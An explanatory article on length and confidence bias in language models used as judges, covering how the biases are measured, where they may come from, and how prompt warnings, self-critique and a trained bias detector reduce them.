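# Reducing Length and Confidence Bias in Language Models That Judge Other Models

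## How a model judges answers, and why length and confidence can mislead it

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers written by other models or by people. Developers began using LLM judges because chat models handle open-ended requests, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child. No program can check those answers against a key, and human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

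But that agreement is an average, so a judge can reach it and still err in the same direction on certain kinds of answer. It may favour answers because they are long or sound confident.

### What a judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, describe judging as a function:

(result, explanation, feedback) = Judge(evaluation type, criteria, items, reference)

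The items are the answers to grade, and the criteria are the standards the judge should apply. The reference, which is optional, is an answer that the evaluator treats as correct and shows to the judge for comparison. Most of what follows concerns two evaluation types.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and asks for a short explanation and a one-letter verdict. It also tells the judge not to let length influence the evaluation, but the criteria of depth and level of detail tend to favour longer answers, since both usually take more words. Many judges also tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only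 when the same answer won both times.

In pointwise scoring, the judge is given one answer and returns either a number (from 1 to 10 in the same paper) or a correct/incorrect verdict. The default prompt for this format lists the same criteria but has no warning about length.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Twenty models make 190 possible pairings, whereas pointwise scoring needs only twenty sets of scores. But pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them side by side.

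Benchmarks use the verdicts to score and rank models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 scores a model's answer at each turn, and the model's result is the average of those scores. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions, a judge compares each of the model's answers with one from a fixed opponent. The public leaderboard ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons they win.

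Verdicts also serve as a training signal. A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Training then pushes a chat model towards answers that score higher. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that a bias in an evaluator distorts comparisons between finished models, while the same bias in a reward model rewards the next model for padding its answers.

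### One example, two biases

Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One answer is "About 70 °C, I think, but I'm not certain." The other is a full paragraph that states, without any doubt, that water boils at exactly 100 °C because the boiling point is a fixed property of the substance. It adds that altitude affects only how well the stove burns, and ends with advice on cooking pasta at high camp. Only the short answer is right, because water boils at a lower temperature where the air pressure is lower.

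A judge that picks the paragraph has made a mistake, but the verdict alone does not show why. The judge may lack the physics knowledge, or the paragraph's length or tone may have swayed it. To find out, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. They can pad the wrong answer further by restating its own claims and check whether the judge chooses it more often. Or they can delete only "I think, but I'm not certain", which barely changes the length. A pair in which a cue is added on purpose while correctness stays the same is called a cue-injected pair.

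Length bias is a judge's preference for longer (or shorter) answers that their quality does not explain. Many papers call the preference for longer answers verbosity bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A judge with 90% accuracy on the first kind of pair and 60% on the second has a length bias of +30 points. A negative value means the judge prefers shorter answers.

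Confidence bias is a preference based on how certain an answer sounds rather than whether it is correct. Hedges express doubt ("I'm not sure") and boosters express certainty ("I am certain"); linguists tend to call them weakeners and strengtheners. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers with and without such phrases. In one pair, similar to the Everest example, a hedged answer correctly gives 53 as the first prime above 50, and a confident one gives 51. Most of the judges favoured plain statements over boosters, and boosters over hedges. The name of the bias is therefore a little misleading, because the judges mostly marked down doubt rather than rewarding added certainty. The size of the penalty varied a good deal from judge to judge.

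### When length and doubt are real evidence

It would be easy to conclude that a judge should ignore both cues. That is too quick, because each of them often carries information.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the quality a judge perceives has two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much an answer contains that the question does not already settle. They asked GPT-4 for answers of different kinds and had GPT-4 compare each kind with its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise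 ones. But when the researchers pasted the same answer three times, it lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. In that experiment, at least, GPT-4 was responding to content rather than word count.

This explains much of the preference for length but doesn't fully justify it. A judge that catches crude padding, such as a text pasted three times, may miss subtler padding. Readers also don't always want more information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one human rater may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. The preference is easy to exploit, too. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logical order, its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to about 70%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the model's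 underlying knowledge had not changed.

Hedges are also evidence about whether an answer is correct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models four-option multiple-choice questions, mostly with prompts that asked them to express how certain they were. Answers with boosters (words that express confidence) were correct 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A judge that doesn't know the right answer would therefore do well to prefer the answer without a hedge. Once the judge can establish which answer is correct, the hedge adds no information about correctness, and any remaining preference against the hedged answer is bias.

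A judge told to pick the correct answer should ignore hedges, but one told to pick the answer that serves the reader better should give some credit for an honest warning. When Zhou and colleagues showed people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions, participants relied on nearly 90% of those with boosters and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of those with hedges. A hedge may therefore save the reader from an error when the answer is wrong, but it makes the reader do an unnecessary search when the answer is right.

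A remedy must therefore remove only the part of the preference that quality does not explain. A remedy that goes further overcorrects, and the judge starts to penalise length or confidence as such, or stops detecting real differences in quality. If the long Everest answer had been correct and had explained air pressure properly, for example, marking it down for its length would also have been an error.

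### The repetitive-list test

The best-known early demonstration of length bias comes from Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information. They then inserted the rephrased items before the originals, doubling the length of each list. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer.

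| Judge | Failure rate on 23 answers |
|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% |

One pair answered a question about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded answer listed transcription and translation twice each. GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more detailed and comprehensive. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer. When given two identical answers, the judges always returned a tie, so the failures do not come from an inability to declare one.

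The judges differed strikingly, but the test was small. GPT-4 failed in two of 23 cases, which is compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 1% to 28%. GPT-4 also wrote the padding that it later judged, which could have helped or hurt it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises a more general problem with this kind of test, which is that lengthening an answer may also change its fluency or style, even when the facts stay the same. The alternative is to compare natural answers of different lengths, but then it is hard to be sure that they are equally good.

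Zheng and colleagues do not state which prompt they used here. Their default pairwise prompt already told the judge to ignore length, so if they used it, that instruction did little to reduce length bias in two of the three judges. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as historical results.

### Where the biases may come from

Researchers have offered two main explanations for these biases. One is that judges learn them from human preference data. Developers train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If people slightly prefer some surface feature, the reward model can learn that preference and exaggerate it.

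Parts of this chain have been tested. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference datasets behind one open reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Although this gap is small, the reward model's average scores differed widely: 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for boosters and −1.86 for hedges. Human raters did not favour boosters either, so the data match the order that judges show.

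The evidence on length supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five surface features, including length. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. These correlations cannot show that the data caused the bias. But the same researchers also shifted reward models' preferences by retraining them on altered pairs, which shows that data can set the bias, though not where the original bias came from.

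One result does not fit this explanation well. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* also tested human judges and found that their verdicts followed correctness rather than hedging. People may behave differently when they pick the answer they like better than when they check which answer is correct, and preference data come mostly from the first task, but this is a guess. Findings from an open reward model also may not apply to the commercial chat models that do most of the judging, and outsiders cannot inspect those models' training data to check.

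The other explanation is that length and tone are easier to check than correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) expect human annotators to take shortcuts and judge fluency before facts. To test a consequence of this, they prompted models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. Hosking et al. also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but could not tell which influenced the other.

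For machine judges, this explanation remains closer to conjecture. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that simple linguistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech, were enough to predict 70% of judges' decisions on mathematical answers. It hypothesises that judges rely partly on such cues instead of the reasoning. But stronger models may both write differently and be right more often, in which case style would predict the verdicts without causing them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary arithmetic problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. This suggests that a judge may not check a solution even when it knows how to solve the problem.

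### Where the remedies act

Warnings add an instruction to the prompt before the judge decides, and self-checks have it review its verdict afterwards. Rewriting evens out the length or tone of the answers before the judge sees them. A rubric, a written list of criteria that often has a scale for each, changes the standards the judge applies. A reference answer gives the judge something to compare the answers with, so that it doesn't have to work out the truth alone. Statistical correction adjusts the scores or win rates after the verdicts, without changing the judge. Further training changes the judge model before it receives any prompt.

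## How large the two biases are, and how they are measured

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers have to measure the bias before and after applying it. They use several measures, which can give very different results. GPT-4o, for example, has almost no length bias by one measure and a large one by another.

### Three measures of bias

The simplest measure is a signed preference score. An experimenter collects pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length, and calculates

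b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

Ties count for neither side, so b runs from −1 (always the shorter answer) to +1 (always the longer one). If a judge sees 50 pairs, picks the longer answer in 30, picks the shorter in 10 and declares 10 ties, then b = 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40. A judge that picks the longer answer in 20 pairs and declares 30 ties also scores +0.40, even though it gives the right verdict, a tie, three times as often, so it also helps to know the number of ties.

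Measuring b is difficult because someone has to make sure the two answers are equally good. The accuracy gap from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (accuracy when the better answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter) avoids this problem because human raters have already marked the better answer in each pair.

The two measures are closely related. The judge in the earlier example, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, picks the longer answer 90% of the time when that is right and 40% of the time when that is wrong. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of pair and the judge never declares a tie, it picks the longer answer in 65% of all pairs and the shorter in 35%. So b = +0.30, which equals the accuracy gap.

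Overall accuracy can hide such a bias. In one benchmark examined in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the more informative answer was worse in only 32% of pairs, so judges that favoured informative answers could score above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the benchmark so that the more informative answer was worse in 50% of pairs, accuracy fell to around 55%, not far above guessing.

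A third measure, the verdict switch rate, suits cue-injected pairs. It is the share of verdicts that change when an experimenter adds a cue:

verdict switch rate = share that go from correct to incorrect + share that go from incorrect to correct

The rate counts changes in both directions, so it can be high even when accuracy barely moves. In EMBER, the benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, hedging both answers changed 22.1% of the verdicts of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Of all verdicts, 10.1% went from correct to incorrect and 12.0% went the other way, so accuracy rose by just 1.9 points and the judge was unstable but not biased. Hedging only the correct answer revealed bias as well as instability, since 30.8% of verdicts changed and 30.5% went from correct to incorrect.

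Some verdicts also change by chance, since a judge may answer differently when it receives the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) correct for this by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that change on repetition. If padding changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 5%, the excess is 7 points. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for this excess is above 5 points. EMBER's switch rate has no such correction, so values of 2% or 3% may be partly noise.

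### Length: padded answers and cut answers

The most useful baseline figures for length bias come from *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026). Soumik tested five judges on two kinds of pair, using a minimal prompt that asked only for a verdict and a reason.

Each of the 50 expansion pairs contains a short answer and a longer version that is meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The pairs cover mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. The short answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. A judge without length bias should declare a tie, or perhaps lean towards the short answer because filler wastes the reader's time.

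Each of the 25 truncation pairs contains a thorough answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to around 40% of its length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

Measuring length bias requires both expansion and truncation pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets every truncation pair right, so only the expansion pairs reveal its bias. A judge that chooses at random scores about zero on the expansion pairs and looks unbiased there, but it gets only about half of the truncation pairs right. The truncation pairs also detect overcorrection. If a remedy made a judge penalize length itself, its expansion score would fall, which looks like progress, but its accuracy on the truncation pairs would fall too.

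| Judge | b on 50 expansion pairs | Accuracy on 25 truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Length bias varies across LLM judges. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it chose the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly the other way. All five judges could recognise a complete answer, so the preference for padding in the top three rows does not come from a general inability to judge content. Claude's negative score may not be a bias, since a mild preference for the shorter version is correct if the filler made the answers worse.

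The samples are small, though. With 50 pairs and few ties, a 95% interval around b extends roughly 0.25 to 0.28 in each direction. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro still score clearly above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude can't be distinguished from zero or from each other. A judge that gets all 25 truncation pairs right could still have a true accuracy of 86%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded answers, and in 16 of the 50 pairs its "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and labeled the answers by their actual length, so in those pairs the longer answer is the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the judges, and may have favored its own padding. Padding by a person, or by a model that has learned to pad in order to win, could look quite different. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer models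 have since replaced the ones he tested.

These scores also understate how much longer answers gain in ordinary use. On a benchmark of questions about images, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found an accuracy gap of 32.9 points for GPT-4o, which scored −0.04 on Soumik's padded pairs. The tasks differ, and so do the answers being compared. In natural pairs the longer answer usually has more content, whereas the padding in Soumik's pairs adds little.

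The researchers checked this by repeating the subtraction with "more informative" in place of "longer". GPT-4o's gap was 59.0 points, and 44.6 when they kept only pairs of nearly equal length. GPT-4o also judged which answers were more informative, so the measure is somewhat circular. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that GPT-4 preferred detailed answers but not repetitive ones. Much of what people call length bias seems to be a preference for answers that offer more information, whether or not it is true, and equalizing word counts would not remove that preference.

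Padding can also make a judge less likely to choose an answer. An earlier benchmark, CALM, padded only the worse answer in each pair, so it could detect a bias toward padding but not a bias against it. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well. They used CALM's 500 questions in mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo had written two answers with the right result, one clearer and more coherent than the other.

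A changed verdict in this test may be justified, because the better answer is better only in being clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear. The prompt also tells the judges to ignore length, so the test doesn't measure how they behave without that instruction.

### Confidence: mostly a penalty on doubt

EMBER is the most detailed test of confidence bias so far. Its pairwise part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. GPT-4o made both from a known good answer, rephrasing it for the correct one and rewriting it with a subtle error for the wrong one. GPT-4o then added hedges and boosters from a list of 40 phrases, the 20 most frequent of each type in outputs that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The researchers sampled these phrases according to how often they occur. The most common booster is "I am confident", and the most common hedge is "I'm not sure".

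Each answer can be plain, boosted or hedged, so every pair comes in nine combinations. The researchers checked the results by hand and edited about 4% of them. They showed each judge the answers in both orders, asked which answer was correct each time, and averaged the two results.

The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent. Where only one answer has a marker, the other is plain. The last column gives the accuracy gap for hedges, which is accuracy when the wrong answer is hedged minus accuracy when the correct answer is hedged.

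| Judge | Both plain | Correct answer boosted | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 7.9 |

All five judges followed the order already described, with plain wording first and hedged wording last. A single hedge on the correct answer pushed Llama-3-8B's accuracy below the 50% expected by chance, but lowered GPT-4o's by only 5 points.

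When the correct answer was hedged, adding boosters to the wrong answer made every judge more accurate (52.2%, up from 46.8%, for Llama-3-8B). If these judges had simply rewarded confidence, boosters would have made them choose the wrong answer more often.

In the "wrong answer hedged" column, the bias raises accuracy because the judge marks down hedged answers, and the hedged answer here is wrong. A test set in which wrong answers are hedged more often than correct ones would make a biased judge look better than it is.

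Some of the penalty may be for bad writing. One of EMBER's published examples has the unnatural wording "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". About a tenth of the hedges are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which contradicts the definitive answer that follows and looks like the start of a refusal. A judge might reasonably mark down such answers for incoherence, although it was asked only which answer was correct.

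The effect can still be large enough to reverse a ranking. In a separate experiment, the researchers had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons without markers, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. This drop of almost 36 points is more than twice the same judge's drop in the table (88.5% to 72.0%), probably because both answers in these pairs could be right, or both wrong. When two answers differ little in other ways, a small penalty decides which one wins, and this is usually the case when developers compare two good models.

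A real model that hedges only its uncertain answers would lose less than this, because it would not hedge every answer. It would still lose something, so a developer who tuned a model against such a judge would have a reason to remove the hedges.

All of EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the gap is smaller for stronger judges, so current models may well do better. More recent work doesn't establish how much better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases, including length and assertiveness, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of the 12. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that, with an ordinary judging prompt, making one candidate's wording more assertive raised the probability of a verdict in that candidate's favour by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

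That last result is the opposite of EMBER's, where boosters did slight harm. One speculative explanation is that judges like prose that sounds assured but dislike explicit announcements of certainty, such as "I am completely certain". A wrong answer in a firm tone could then win even though the phrase "I am certain" does not help it.

The design of the pairs also limits what a test can detect. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) built 500 pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In every pair, the wrong answer is assertive and the correct one is hedged. A low score shows that tone misled the judge, but not whether the assertiveness or the hedging was responsible. EMBER, which varies the two separately, suggests it would mostly be the hedging. A more serious drawback for testing remedies is that a judge that had learned to always pick the less confident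 answer would get a perfect score.

EMBER is also limited to English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of the markers GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges, while 80% of those it used in Mandarin were boosters. If judges penalise hedges equally in every language, the same model would lose more in Japanese than in Mandarin, even if its answers were equally correct.

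### How human raters respond to the same cues

LLM judges are usually evaluated against human verdicts, so it matters whether people have these biases too. Two studies appear to disagree about confidence bias in people.

The EMBER researchers gave 100 of the benchmark's factual questions to nine people in three groups. One group saw plain answers, another saw boosted answers and the third saw hedged answers. Accuracy was 87.3% in the first two groups and 87.0% in the third. The researchers concluded that people judge correctness and ignore confidence markers.

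But every participant also saw the reference answer. Someone who knows that the right answer is "Neil Young" only has to check whether the response names him, so tone has little chance to affect the verdict. Several LLM judges marked down hedged answers even when they had the reference, so people and those judges did differ on this task. The test was also small, with 300 verdicts per group, and could have missed a difference of about 5 points. Agreement between raters was lowest in the group that saw hedges.

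The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues read assertive and cautious news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with no reference answer. One group marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive the text was. The researchers estimated the true error rate by annotating 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

Besides missing more factual errors in the assertive texts, the crowdworkers were misled by the tone of the cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in these than in texts written without any instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

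This study also has weaknesses. The researchers set the standard themselves, knowing what they were testing and seeing the tone of each text. The instructions changed the content along with the tone, and the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% (the main analysis excludes refusals). The two studies are still compatible. People who can check an answer against a key seem to ignore how sure it sounds, while people who would have to do their own research rely on tone as a shortcut.

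When Hosking and colleagues modelled which errors lowered the crowdworkers' overall quality scores, refusing to answer had the largest effect and factual errors had a much smaller one. They also compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. They rightly call this result preliminary, because the two models differ in many other ways.

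### Why human agreement can reward a biased judge

Human agreement is the share of cases in which a judge and human raters reach the same verdict. If the raters share a bias with the judge, that bias raises the judge's agreement score.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, 80 have a plainly better answer that everyone recognizes. In the other 20, the wrong answer is assertive and the correct one is hedged, and human raters choose the assertive answer in 12. A judge that always finds the correct answer agrees with the humans on 80 + 8 = 88 pairs. A judge that gets the 80 clear pairs right but always chooses the assertive answer in the other 20 agrees on 80 + 12 = 92, so it scores higher despite making 20 mistakes. A remedy that corrected all 20 mistakes would lower its agreement with humans by four percentage points.

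The accuracy gap has the same limitation, because it also takes human choices as correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* states that human annotators have zero bias under its definition. The gap measures how much more a judge prefers longer answers than the raters do, so it can be zero if both prefer length to the same degree. The expansion pairs and EMBER avoid this problem because the experimenters fix in advance which answer is correct or that neither is better, but the text they use is artificial.

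Agreement with human raters is a poor measure of a judge's bias. In Soumik's baseline runs on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o both agreed with human raters 65% of the time, but on the expansion pairs one scored +0.44 and the other −0.04. Human agreement is still useful for checking that a judge can still recognise the qualities people care about, many of which no constructed test covers.

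## Warning the judge, or asking it to check its own verdict

The remedy that takes the least computation is to tell the judge about the bias before it decides, as the default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues already did for length. Another approach, which takes more computation, is to let the judge decide first and then have the same model or a second one check the verdict for signs of bias. Neither approach changes the judge model itself, so both can be used with commercial models that only their owners can retrain.

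### Three procedures

A warning is a few sentences added to the judge's prompt, and the judge still gives one verdict in one call. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the length warning defines verbosity bias and states that a longer answer is not necessarily more correct. It tells the judge not to mark an answer down for being short, and to consider only whether the final answer is right. The confidence warning states that overconfidence can hide falsehoods and tells the judge not to penalise phrases such as "I think".

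Self-critique takes three calls to the same model. In the first, the judge gives a verdict under the ordinary prompt, without an explanation. In the second, the model receives the question, both answers, the verdict and a definition of one bias. It reasons step by step about whether that bias influenced the verdict, then answers yes or no, and is told to answer yes only if the evidence is clear and specific. In the third, the judge sees its earlier verdict and the critique, which it may disregard, and decides again. In the Everest example, the critique would help if it pointed out that the long, confident paragraph is wrong about air pressure, but not if it found the paragraph more thorough and left the verdict alone.

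In the remaining procedure, a separate model trained for the task critiques the verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, call this model the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, or RBD. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands. If it finds bias, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds none or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

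### How RBD is trained, and its own results

A detector needs examples of verdicts that bias caused. Yang and colleagues count a verdict as biased if the judge picks the right answer in an ordinary pair but the wrong one after they add the cue.

To test length bias, the researchers started from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each ordinary pair contains a correct solution and a wrong one from a small model, Gemma-2B. The two are similar in length, averaging 103 and 139 tokens (word pieces) respectively. To add the length cue, the researchers cut the correct solution down to its final number and left the wrong one as it was. For a problem that asks how many children are following an ice cream truck, the correct solution becomes just "25", while the wrong one still gives several lines of reasoning that end in 5.

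They built similar sets for three other biases: preferring an answer because of its position, because 90% of people supposedly like it, or because its wording is cheerful. None of the four sets covers confidence.

A large reasoning model, the teacher, then received each altered pair along with the judge's verdict, the judge's name and the type of bias. It wrote an analysis ending in yes or no. The researchers kept the analysis only if that last word matched the label from their comparison, which left about 1,670 examples, 450 of them on length. Finally, they trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the analyses, by minimising

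loss = −log P(analysis and label | answers, verdict, judge's name, definitions of the biases)

The detector's input includes the judge's name because the prompt states that larger models tend to judge more reliably. Whether the detector flags a verdict therefore depends partly on which model gave it.

The researchers also trained a version on the yes/no labels alone. It did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on a new set of length pairs in which the longer answer was always right. The shorter answer had always been right in its training data, and it had learned that rule instead of learning to detect bias. The version trained on full analyses still did well on the new set. However, that test measured only how well the detector labelled verdicts, not what the judge did next.

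The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 length pairs, with the 8-billion-parameter detector in the last column. The "no cue" column, calculated from the study's verdict counts, shows each judge's accuracy when both answers were worked solutions.

| Judge | No cue | With cue | With cue and RBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 71.6 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 52.8 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 |
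| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.8 | 22.6 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 | 56.2 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 95.5 | 61.9 | 93.7 |

The gains are large, averaging 37.2 points. But a remedy that only removed the bias should return a judge to roughly its "no cue" accuracy, and six of the eight judges end up above it. The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-8B, which was right about half the time with no cue but reached 92% with the detector. Either the detector solves the problem and passes the solution on, or it favors the short answer, which is always correct in this set.

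Some evidence supports the first explanation. When GPT-4o received only the detector's yes or no, its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. With the full analysis it rose to 91.2%, so most of the improvement came from the detector's reasoning rather than the warning alone.

One of the published analyses is less reassuring, because the judge reached the right verdict after a faulty analysis. The problem was to work out how many minutes a sleepwalker slept in her bed, and the correct answer is 452. The judge first chose the longer answer, which was presented with a false claim that 90% of people preferred it. The detector calculated 498 and declared 452 wrong, but still concluded that the judge's choice was biased. The judge then switched to 452.

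The effect was smaller outside mathematics. On short factual questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the same detector raised accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%. That removed about 29% of the judge's errors, compared with 83% on the mathematics pairs. In a test with equal numbers of biased and unbiased verdicts, about 16% of the verdicts the detector flagged as biased were false alarms.

### The three procedures on the same pairs

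*The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares all three procedures on newer judges: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. It uses 500 pairs for each bias. The length pairs are the altered mathematics pairs from the RBD study, and the confidence pairs are the TruthfulQA pairs described earlier, in which wrong answers are assertive and correct answers are hedged. The ordinary prompt already includes an instruction to avoid any potential bias, so the warning column shows what a specific warning adds to a general one.

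| Bias | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique | RBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 91.6 |

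The warning about length told the judge exactly what to look at, the final number, but it barely changed accuracy. Out of 500 verdicts, Claude got six more right, gpt-oss three fewer and Gemma five fewer. Yang and colleagues had found much the same with Llama-3.1-70B, where a sentence about length raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6%.

Self-critique did much better for two of the judges. It cut Gemma's errors from 118 to 42 and Claude's from 30 to 7, but gpt-oss's only from 25 to 21. This may be because the ordinary prompt and the warning prompt both forbid any explanation, so the judge may have to choose between two numbers without working out the problem, while the critique lets it calculate. gpt-oss reasons before it answers by default, which may be why the critique helped it less.

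The results for confidence bias were different. The warning roughly halved the errors for gpt-oss (38 to 20) and Gemma (36 to 18), and self-critique did no better despite using three calls. Claude got 495 of 500 right without either remedy, so we can't use its results to assess them. The warning may work here because tone is easier to discount. The judge doesn't have to calculate anything, and the questions concern well-known misconceptions, so it probably knows the answer already.

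RBD lowered confidence accuracy for two of the three judges, but only by five and six verdicts, and differences of that size can arise by chance. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, call a judge's chance reversals flipping noise. If a judge's underlying accuracy is a and it flips each verdict with probability q, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

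With a = 95% and q = 2%, the judge would score 93.2%. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* set the judges to always pick the likeliest next word, which should keep q small. Even so, Claude's self-critique scored 98.6% on length in the main experiment and 98.2% in a side experiment with nearly the same prompt. It is safer to conclude that RBD didn't help with confidence than that it did harm. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since RBD's training included no confidence examples. The warning's 3.6-point gains are harder to dismiss because they are larger and appear in two judges.

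The side experiment tested whether a model asked to critique its own verdict simply defends it. The researchers told Claude in one run that the verdict under review was its own, and in another that it came from a different model. The results differed by no more than 0.8 points on any of seven biases, so Claude, at least, did not go easier on itself.

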